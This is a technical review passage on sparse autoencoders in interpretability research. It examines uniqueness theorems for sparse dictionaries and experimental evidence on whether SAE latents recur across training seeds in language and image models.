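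The uniqueness theorems assume that the activation f(x) equals Az(x) exactly for every input x, where the dictionary A has M directions and the code z(x) has at most K non-zero entries, all positive. They also require a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This condition, the lower half of the restricted isometry property, ensures that the activation determines the code for a given A.

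The richness condition requires that, for each possible set of K features, the strengths that occur do not all lie in a finite number of subspaces of dimension less than K. If K is 2, for example, the points for a given pair of features must not all fall on a finite number of lines, as they would if the two features were always equally strong.

A rival dictionary with m latents, at most k of them active, counts as efficient if any one of these holds:

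- it has the same width and sparsity level, so m = M and k = K;
- it uses fewer active latents, so k < K, at any width;
- it is narrower and uses less than twice as many active latents, so m < M and k < 2K.

The theorem is that A is the only efficient dictionary that describes every activation exactly, up to the order of its directions. So no exact description uses fewer active latents, and removing even one direction from the dictionary forces some input to use at least twice as many.

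For the coloured shapes, the nine-latent dictionary of combinations needs only one active latent per input, so it is efficient in Peng and colleagues' sense. But it fails once colour and shape vary independently in strength, because the blue squares then span a plane and a single "blue square" latent can represent only one line in it. The theorem generalises this observation, but in addition to independent strengths it requires red to occur together with blue.

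The proof begins much as Hillar and Sommer's does. For a given set of K true features, the rival dictionary has finitely many possible sets of latents. If each set covered only a smaller subspace of the strengths, the points would all lie in finitely many smaller subspaces, which would violate the richness condition. So one set of rival latents must span everything the K features span. That set must contain at least K latents, which rules out every rival with k < K. If the widths and sparsity levels are equal, intersecting the spans isolates single directions, as before.

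Rivals narrower than A need a new argument. Peng and colleagues link each true feature to the rival latents that reconstruct its direction. By Hall's marriage theorem, every feature can be paired with a latent of its own exactly when each group of features has at least as many linked latents as features. Groups of up to 2K features meet this condition because their directions are linearly independent. Groups of up to K features have fewer than 2K linked latents, because one active set of the rival covers them all. They prove that these two facts together imply the condition for groups of every size. Each of the M features therefore has its own latent, so the rival cannot be narrower than A.

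They also prove a bound for larger reductions in width, which holds for almost every A. In 768 dimensions, a rival dictionary with a fifth fewer latents than A, but still more than 768, would need at least 155 active latents on some input.

This strong result depends on strong assumptions. Richness requires every set of K features to occur together on some input, even though many features exclude each other and others, such as "dog" and "animal", form hierarchies. Peng and colleagues treat hierarchies in a separate theorem. Taken literally, richness also requires infinitely many inputs when K is 2 or more, because finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines, but a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many inputs. The finite counts in the earlier theorems suggest that this idealisation is harmless. Requiring every combination is harder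 to justify. Garfinkle and Hillar were able to drop that requirement, but only when comparing dictionaries at the same sparsity level.

The theorem also requires each rival dictionary to satisfy the lower isometry condition itself, a requirement that Hillar and Sommer did not need. It does not cover dictionaries with at least M latents that activate more than K of them, so it does not help an analyst who has set both the width and the sparsity level too high. Most importantly, it concerns only exact descriptions, so it does not determine how different two dictionaries can be when each leaves 15% of the squared length of the activations unexplained.

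### Nearly the same dictionary, nearly the same codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and error limit but activate different latents, so a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

The theorem proves only that a dictionary with this defect exists, although their abstract presents it as a theoretical demonstration that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. In the dictionary they construct, every direction lies in the same k-dimensional subspace. For the SAE sizes above, all 4,096 directions would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space. A properly conducted training run would not produce such a dictionary unless the activations themselves were almost confined to 40 dimensions. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained SAEs have unstable codes.

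The positive result replaces the restricted isometry property with a weaker one. Checking the full property for k = 40 would mean examining every set of 80 directions, and there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ of them. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets that occur in the data, where each set combines the latents active on one input with those active on another. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. It allows a dictionary to contain badly overlapping directions as long as they never appear together in one of these sets.

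Their theorem considers two SAEs of the same width that both satisfy this property at a level δ below 1. It also assumes that:

- for every latent, there are two inputs whose active sets have only that latent in common;
- within each active set, the strengths vary in all k dimensions;
- the reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit on every input.

Under these conditions, the latents of the two SAEs pair up one to one, and the differences between paired directions and between their codes shrink to zero as the error does. The proof follows that of the exact theorems, with small angles between subspaces in place of equality. Each active set spans a subspace, and low error forces a subspace from one SAE to lie close to a subspace from the other. When two active sets share a single latent, their subspaces intersect along that latent's direction.

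The limit on the error ε is explicit:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k (α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The number ζ measures how varied the codes within an active set are. It cannot exceed the length of the codes, so we can calculate the largest error the theorem could allow. For activations of length 1 and k = 40, even ideal values of δ and ζ limit the error to about 0.007, or a squared error of about 0.00004, on every input. The nearly perfect runs on artificial data had an average squared error of 0.001, so they fall outside the guarantee. The general formula for ζ makes the limit at least thirty orders of magnitude smaller. The theorem is useful for describing what happens as error vanishes and for listing what can go wrong, but its guarantee does not cover any SAE trained so far.

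The published proof also needed a correction because its condition on varied strengths was too weak. The authors discovered this while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The condition required one varied batch of inputs that share an active set in the first SAE, but the proof works only if those inputs also share an active set in the second SAE, which the condition did not ensure. The corrected condition requires the strengths to spread over a region of positive volume, so that some varied batch shares an active set in both SAEs however the second SAE divides up the inputs. The Lean version checks the bounds on directions and codes, but it assumes without proof that the corrected condition guarantees such a batch.

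### Agreement on artificial and real activations

To test the theory, Nelson and colleagues trained four SAE designs from several random seeds each, always with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. The first is the standard TopK SAE, and each later design adds one change to the one before it. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients and keeps the 40 largest in absolute value. The iSAE (identifiable SAE) adds the overlap penalty, applied to the 80 latents that respond most strongly to an input. The iSAE-ME adds the multi-step encoder, with five steps.

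They ran these designs on four sets of activations. Two were artificial, one built from random directions and one from clustered directions, which are more similar to each other. The other two came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2-Base, an image model. After pairing up the latents of two runs, they measured the overlap on each input as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 latents active in each run, an overlap of 0.4 means that about 23 match, and 0.63 means about 31. They also computed this overlap using orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's own encoder.

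| Activations | Design | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap, SAE encoder | Overlap, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Artificial, clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
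| | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
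| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

AbsTopK on random directions produces a stable dictionary but unstable codes. Two runs learn very similar directions, but their encoders share only about 26 of 40 active latents. Using matching pursuit with the same dictionaries raises the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the encoder causes the instability. The five-step encoder removes the gap.

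On the real networks, by contrast, no design has an overlap above 0.631. Matching pursuit does worse than the SAE's own encoder in every row, so a better solver does not reveal hidden agreement. The encoders from two runs have the same simple form and the same training, so they may produce similar codes even where the dictionary allows several. If so, part of the agreement between codes comes from the encoder's design and is not evidence about the network. But matching pursuit is greedy and can miss the best code, so this explanation is only a possibility.

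Nelson and colleagues attribute the shortfall on real activations mainly to training getting stuck during optimisation. They point out that the iSAE-ME has the lowest error on Pythia-160M, so its encoder is evidently expressive enough, yet its runs agree less. Other possible explanations are that the SAEs are too small or that the activations do not fit the model, either because they have no exact sparse description or because they have many approximate ones of similar quality.

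The relation between error and agreement gives some evidence about this. On both artificial datasets, the design with by far the lowest error also has the highest agreement, but on both real networks, the design with the lowest error has the lowest agreement, for both directions and active latents. If there were one right dictionary of this width and sparsity level, designs that got closer to it should also get closer to each other. The pattern in the table would be natural if there were many approximate descriptions of similar quality, because a more flexible encoder can make more of them work.

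Overlap between directions does not explain the difference. By the paper's measure, the iSAE-ME dictionaries for Pythia-160M overlap less than those for the clustered artificial data (0.132 against 0.230). They should therefore be easier to recover, but they agree much less.

This evidence counts against optimisation as the whole explanation but doesn't exclude it. A squared error of 0.148 is far from zero, and an SAE that far from the right dictionary could improve its fit without moving towards it. A dictionary that is too small could also produce disagreement, as different runs choose different subsets of the features. Comparing the final loss of each run would help to separate these explanations, because if training gets stuck, the runs with the lowest losses should agree more than the others. Training SAEs on artificial data with known defects, such as more features than latents or a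 component that isn't sparse, would also help. The defect that reproduces the reversed relation between error and agreement would be the best candidate for what happens in Pythia-160M.

Although the four SAE designs differed in agreement, they were almost equally accurate at detecting concepts chosen in advance, a common use of SAEs. Nelson and colleagues measured accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909 using latents from Pythia-160M. Success at this task is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is unique.

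### Which assumptions an analyst can check

Garfinkle and Hillar point out that an analyst can apply their uniqueness theorem to a learned solution without knowing the true features. If the learned dictionary and codes meet the theorem's conditions, every other dictionary of the same size that fits the data equally well must be close to the learned one. In principle, an analyst could then establish uniqueness from a single training run, without comparing seeds.

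Only some of the conditions can be checked in practice. An analyst can compute coherence by comparing all 8.4 million pairs of directions, but no dictionary of this size can pass the coherence test at k = 40. Certifying the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large dictionaries in general. An analyst can also look for pairs of inputs whose active sets share exactly one latent, and for inputs that have the same active set with varied strengths. The second search may well find none, because few inputs are likely to share exactly the same 40 active latents.

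The approximate isometry property is the most practical to estimate. Nelson and colleagues score how far the active directions are from being perpendicular, with zero meaning exactly perpendicular. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, the standard TopK SAE scores 0.183, and the overlap penalty lowers this to 0.114, close to the random value. But the score is an average over 80 dimensions, and the theorem depends on the worst of them. If the active directions were fully dependent in one dimension, the codes would no longer be unique, but the score would rise by only about 0.01.

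These checks all examine learned latents, so passing them would not show that the latents are the network's features. No one can test richness among the features themselves until those features have been found. Reconstruction error is the only direct evidence for or against the assumption that activations are sparse linear sums. An error near zero with few latents active would strongly support it. With about 15% of the squared length left over, the remainder could be rare features that the dictionary has no room for, or structure that no sparse dictionary would capture.

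## Agreement between training runs that differ only in random seed

Researchers can rarely verify the uniqueness conditions on a single dictionary, so most test uniqueness more directly by retraining the same SAE from different random initial weights and counting how many latents reappear. Reported figures for language models range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because the SAEs themselves differ and partly because researchers count reappearing latents in different ways.

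### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so the comparison starts from a cosine matrix, which has one row for each latent in the first dictionary and one column for each latent in the second. Each entry is the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions. The analyst then needs a rule for matching latents across the two dictionaries.

Best-match pairing matches each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so two latents can share a partner. One-to-one pairing doesn't allow this, and usually uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents A and B have similarities of 0.95 and 0.80 to latent C in the other dictionary, and of 0.30 and 0.10 to latent D. Best-match pairing assigns C to both, and both clear the usual threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with D and B with C,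 because 0.30 + 0.80 is more than 0.95 + 0.10. Only B now counts as matched, even though A is nearly identical to C.

The choice between the two matching rules seems to matter little on real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that most latents get the same partner under either rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the sets of latents the two rules count as matched are almost identical, with an overlap of 0.978.

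Whether the encoder must also match matters much more. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match the same latent in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both kinds of rule to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the stricter rule.

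*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to match features by both encoder and decoder directions. It proves that if runs converge on one common set of these directions, the two matchings agree with probability approaching one as the training data grow. If the matchings often disagree, the runs have probably not converged on such a set.

Some researchers report an average similarity instead of a share above a threshold, and the two are hard to compare. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8 and passes the threshold, or that three quarters of the pairs match exactly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2.

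Whether a latent counts as stable also depends on the number of runs. A latent with a 75% chance of reappearing in any other run has a 56% chance of reappearing in both of two other runs, and almost no chance of reappearing in at least 95 of 100. A latent that appears stable in a three-seed study may therefore prove intermittent in a larger one.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Matched latents fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low similarity. By the strict definition, two runs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, which is about fifty times larger, runs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

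They also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for nine in total. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other runs, about 1% would be missing from all eight. The actual figure was about 35%. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur across runs, which a single percentage for a whole dictionary doesn't show.

Many of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only that description scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying which texts activated the latent, but the latent's similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations rather than a universal list of the features a model "truly" uses.

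Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, think that this is too pessimistic. They argue that suitable design choices can make runs highly consistent, and that researchers should report this consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They measure it by pairing latents one-to-one between runs and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reach about 0.80. Pairs with similar directions also had similar automatically generated explanations.

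According to the paper's 2025 preprint, that figure comes from trying a range of settings for each SAE design and keeping the one with the highest agreement across three runs. So 0.80 is closer to the highest agreement a TopK SAE can reach at this width than to what an analyst should expect. Of the 16,383 pairs in the preprint's breakdown, 83% have a similarity above 0.58.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Most latents were therefore at one extreme or the other, but about 38% fell in between.

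In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used the same matching rule on the smaller Pythia-70M, with three seeds and three values of k. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3% at k = 256.

| Study | Network | Latents | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
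| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match of at least 0.7 in 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder match of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% (k = 64) |

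These results conflict less than they appear to. The lowest figures in the table come from the strictest definition and the widest dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider. All of these runs also used the same data order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes latents easier to match, so agreement between fully independent runs may be lower.

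### Checks on the matches

The matches are not due to chance. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one run's dictionary before comparing it with another run's. The rotation preserves all the angles within the dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other run, and no pair reached 0.7 after the rotation.

As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the agreement depends on what the network has learned by using the same procedure to train SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, although automatic interpretation still gave many of the latents high scores. This suggests that recurring latents reflect structure that training the network puts into its activations. A control on Gaussian data with matched covariance is still needed, because the directions of greatest variance also differ between the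 activations of random and trained networks.

Two latents can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs, so Lim and colleagues also compared when matched latents are active. Across tokens, the activations of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90. The median for the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the algorithm was probably not just picking any nearby direction.

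Even so, 0.7 is a low bar if the claim is that two latents do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for the squared difference between what two latents add to the activations, relative to the size of the first latent's contribution:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' coefficients across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best r gives 1 − c²ρ². With c = 0.7 and perfectly matching coefficients (ρ = 1), that is 0.51, so about half of the first latent's squared contribution is still missing. Li's tolerance of 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. If ρ is 0.9, c must be at least about 0.96.

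Li tested this on two image models by removing a latent's contribution, separately removing its match's, and comparing the changes in the model's output. The changes were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and width. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and tested each with its one-to-one match, however dissimilar their directions were, so these percentages don't apply to pairs above 0.7 alone.

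### What the recurring latents contribute

Latents that fire often recur across seeds more reliably than latents that fire rarely. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. In the GPT-2 runs, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Automatic explanations of unstable latents tended to mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while explanations of stable ones more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles.

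Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by masking some of each, which means setting them to zero before the decoder rebuilds the activation. Unstable latents are rarer, so they masked four of them for every stable one. They measured how much reconstruction accuracy fell and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the damaged reconstruction. Masking stable latents did far more harm on both measures.

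Together, four average unstable latents are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, so rarity alone can't explain the unstable latents' small effect. They must also contribute less each time they are active. But these figures are averages over all tokens, which can hide the importance of very rare latents.

In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from many runs. They pooled the latents, discarded any with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 that had recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. It also contained fewer unstable latents, but that is partly because they had selected for stability, so the reconstruction and benchmark results are more informative.

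This counts against uniqueness at this width, although it can also look like progress towards a canonical dictionary. The pooled dictionary and an ordinary one have the same number of latents and similar accuracy, but they contain different latents. The further training also moved some of the pooled latents towards less repeatable directions. Some run-specific directions therefore seem to be present because they lower the loss, so better optimisation might not remove them.

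Whether a latent recurs across seeds is fairly predictable from a single run. Lim and colleagues found that the best single predictor was crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranks them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. A combination of six such statistics reaches 87%.

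Lim and colleagues had expected less agreement in crowded regions, because crowding seems to leave more freedom in where each direction goes. But the activations of matched latents agreed best in the most crowded regions, with a median correlation of 0.95 against 0.87 in the most isolated ones. This counts against the explanation that a crowded region simply always contains some direction close enough to pass the matching threshold. Lim and colleagues suggest instead that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run devotes capacity.

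### Undertraining, dead latents and the wrong k

Short training explains much of the instability in some studies. In Lim and colleagues' runs at k = 64, 15% of the latents they could label as stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, and 76% were after a billion. Most of the rise came in the middle of training, so a modest difference in training length could produce a large difference in reported agreement. This may partly explain why Jedryszek and Crook, working on the same layer of the same model, found that fewer than 10% of latents in their ordinary TopK SAEs had a close decoder match, though their dictionaries were also twice as wide.

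But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, only slightly below its value at 1 billion. Undertraining therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining instability. Poor local minima could still explain it, because a run stuck in one won't leave it just because training continues.

Dead latents, which never fire, have nearly arbitrary directions, which lowers agreement between runs. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, only 0.17% of latents were dead at k = 64, too few to affect the result much, but 69% were dead at k = 256. Counting only live latents at k = 256 raised the stable share from 3% to about 16%, and recalibrating the threshold for each k gave similar figures. Something else must therefore account for most of the gap in stable share between k = 64 and k = 256.

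Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Dead latents may also help explain this disagreement. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose, in discussion of their paper, suggested that different rates of dead latents may be partly responsible. The data in Song and colleagues' preprint fit this suggestion, because their L1 SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, which lowered their average stability.

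Gerasimov and colleagues' results agree with Paulo and Belrose's. In an L1 SAE on GPT-2 with about 62 active latents, 81% of the latents were stable and almost none were unstable. However, the SAE left 16.7% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 10.8% for a TopK SAE at k = 64. Even at k = 32, TopK left less unexplained (13.8%), and 62% of its latents were stable. The L1 SAE's high agreement between seeds is therefore little evidence about whether a more accurate description of the activations would be unique.

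Agreement between seeds consistently falls as k rises. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% and more than doubled the unstable share. The collapse at k = 256 in Pythia-70M may have a geometric cause. The spark condition requires at least 2k dimensions, and the model's activations have 512, so k = 256 is the largest value at which codes can be unique even without error. With any realistic error, very different sets of 256 latents could fit an activation about equally well.

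On artificial data, Song and colleagues found that agreement falls when k is too high or too low, and they propose using agreement to find the right k. For GPT-2, agreement kept rising as k fell to 32, the lowest value tested, while reconstruction got worse. The right k may be lower still, but a very low k can also force the SAE to use repeatable combinations of features instead of separate features, as in the example of the nine coloured shapes. The k with the highest agreement may therefore not be the right one.

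Too many latents can lower agreement between runs, as a high k can. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 true directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best one-to-one matches to the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The comparison with the true directions uses only 80 latents from each run, while the comparison between runs also includes the other 80, which have no fixed target. With too few latents (80 for 800 true directions), agreement fell to 0.60 because each run could represent only some of the directions.

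### Low agreement when a true dictionary exists

Under all of these explanations, the activations could still have a canonical dictionary that SAEs are bad at finding. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows SAEs failing in this way on synthetic activations whose true dictionary is known. Each activation had 768 dimensions and was the sum of about 60 randomly chosen dictionary directions with varying strengths. When the dictionary had 3,072 directions, TopK SAEs recovered them with an average similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the average fell to 0.18. The best match among that many random directions would have a similarity of about 0.14, so the SAEs had recovered almost none of the dictionary.

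Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL) is based on the view that the encoder of a standard SAE causes the disagreement between seeds. The encoder has to estimate each code in a single step, and errors in the codes then distort the updates to the dictionary. ConSDL instead solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation to find a good sparse code under the current dictionary. It then re-estimates the strengths of the selected latents without the sparsity penalty, and discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

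ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where some features were far more common than others. The better codes had to be used during training. When Choi and colleagues kept a trained ReLU SAE's dictionary and only recomputed its codes, the correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the smallest dictionary but only from 0.16 to 0.17 for the largest.

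Low agreement between ordinary SAEs therefore doesn't refute a canonical basis, as Nelson and colleagues' artificial data also showed. A better test is to take a method that succeeds on difficult artificial data and apply it to a real network. Across two language models and two image models, ConSDL reached an average similarity of 0.84 between directions and a correlation of 0.78 between coefficients. These scores are well above the average for the six SAE designs in the comparison, but ConSDL's similarity between directions is only 1.9% above that of the best design.

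A method that turned near-total failure into near-perfect recovery on artificial data improved on the best existing design by less than 0.02 on real activations. Nelson and colleagues' multi-step encoder showed a similar gap between artificial and real data. Poor inference is therefore unlikely to be the main reason runs on real networks disagree, unless real activations are difficult in a way that none of the artificial datasets captured. Choi and colleagues mention several possible difficulties, including more concepts, stronger imbalances in frequency, and concepts that don't correspond to single directions. The last of these would mean that the activations don't fit the model.

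### High agreement that comes from the method

Removing the differences between runs is an easy way to make them agree. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAEs in which every dictionary direction must be a weighted average of real activations or of cluster centres computed from them. The paper reported much better stability than for standard SAEs, with little or no loss of accuracy.

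Brzozowski and Chung found that all the archetypal runs in this comparison started from the same dictionary, an advantage that the standard SAEs lacked. The initial directions came from cluster centres computed by a deterministic procedure, so the distance between two archetypal runs was zero before training. On Pythia-160M, it stayed at zero throughout. When they gave the archetypal SAEs random starting points, the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) to the nearest direction in the other run was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint had slowed convergence.

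They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is convergence from different starting points. Only stabilisation is evidence about the activations. SAEs can also share a starting point by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains some of the reported similarity between SAEs on adjacent layers.

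Using cosine similarity as the metric can add to the effect. Activations often form a cloud far from the origin, so vectors from the origin to different parts of the cloud point in similar directions. In Brzozowski and Chung's data from Pythia-160M, the cluster centres had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.36. Subtracting the mean activation first reduced this to 0.002.

With a penalty on large weights, the runs do start from different initial weights. Jedryszek and Crook added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, and the strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. About 600 of those were shared, against at most about 330 without the penalty, so most of the increase in the percentage comes from having fewer live latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that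 an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one.

Duplicate latents can also raise the score, because several copies of one easily found direction give a dictionary several chances to match. A version of ConSDL without the penalty on similar latents had a higher average similarity between runs on Pythia-160M than the full method (0.84 against 0.81). It contained more than 3,000 duplicated latents, and its score fell once Choi and colleagues removed them.

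### What agreement across seeds can establish

In the GPT-2 experiments, about a quarter of a dictionary's latents, on average, have no close counterpart in another run. An individual TopK dictionary of this kind is therefore not canonical as a whole, even if the network has a canonical basis. Anyone who reports a finding about a single latent should at least check that the latent recurs in other runs.

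If a latent recurs in nearly all of many runs with different initial weights, and its matches are active on the same inputs, then the initial weights didn't determine it. It could still depend on choices that all the runs shared. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across runs and recovery of the true dictionary, but every dataset they compared had a true dictionary, so the correlation can't be used to determine whether a real network has one.

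The best candidates for canonical features are therefore the latents that recur across seeds, such as the 52% in GPT-2, rather than all the latents in any one dictionary. Training with more seeds would identify these latents more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether they also appear in a dictionary twice as wide.

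## When a subspace or a curve recurs but its directions do not

About a tenth of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries reappear in almost no other run. The other runs may lack latents with the same function, or they may cover the same part of activation space with different directions. In the second case, the individual directions wouldn't be canonical, but the subspace they span (the set of all their linear combinations) might be.

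### Features that need more than one coordinate

A multidimensional feature is one whose value takes more than one number to record. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a position on a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51 and so on round to Sunday at 309. The activation then contains the term

cos θ · u + sin θ · v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 and θ is the angle for the day. The first coordinate is 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so identifying the day takes both. Such a feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

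The circle is also a simple example of a feature manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface along which the activation moves as a concept changes value. The circle has one dimension because a single angle fixes a position on it, but the subspace that contains it has two.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses SAEs to search for irreducible features in language models and reports circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition, such as finding the day four days after Friday. The circles also represent time continuously, so positions between two days are meaningful.

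This continuity matters for uniqueness. If the activations only ever lay in seven fixed directions, one latent per day would reconstruct them all with one latent active, and no other set of seven could. A full circle has no such landmarks. With two latents active, a dictionary of three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees reconstructs every point exactly, and so does one with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The point at 90 degrees has these two codes:

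- 0.58 for the latent at 0 degrees and 1.15 for the latent at 120 degrees;
- 1.15 for the latent at 60 degrees and 0.58 for the latent at 180 degrees.

Both codes have zero reconstruction error, use two latents and have the same L1 penalty. But the most similar latents from the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. An analyst who used the usual threshold of 0.7 would find no matches, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

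With more latents on the circle, the same threshold of 0.7 has the opposite fault: latents count as matched even though their positions are arbitrary. If seven latents are evenly spaced around the circle, turning them all by half a step leaves each with a similarity of 0.90 to its nearest counterpart, so all seven count as matched. In a ten-dimensional subspace, by contrast, two random directions reach a similarity of 0.7 less than 1% of the time. So if arbitrary axes explain the unmatched latents in real dictionaries, those latents probably lie in subspaces that have more than two dimensions or contain very few latents.

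### The region that unstable latents share

Gerasimov and colleagues examined the region occupied by their unstable latents, those that reappear in at most 5% of runs. They measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. The calculation uses singular values, which measure how far the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular axes. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in their total, then

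effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A set that extends equally along r axes has effective rank r. In samples of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 498 out of 768, and stable latents about 621. Latents that reappeared in at most 1% of runs had an effective rank of about 451.

Unstable latents occupy a similar subspace in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the r axes that best fit one run's unstable latents, then measured how much of another run's unstable directions those axes captured. The axes captured nearly as much as the second run's own r best axes.

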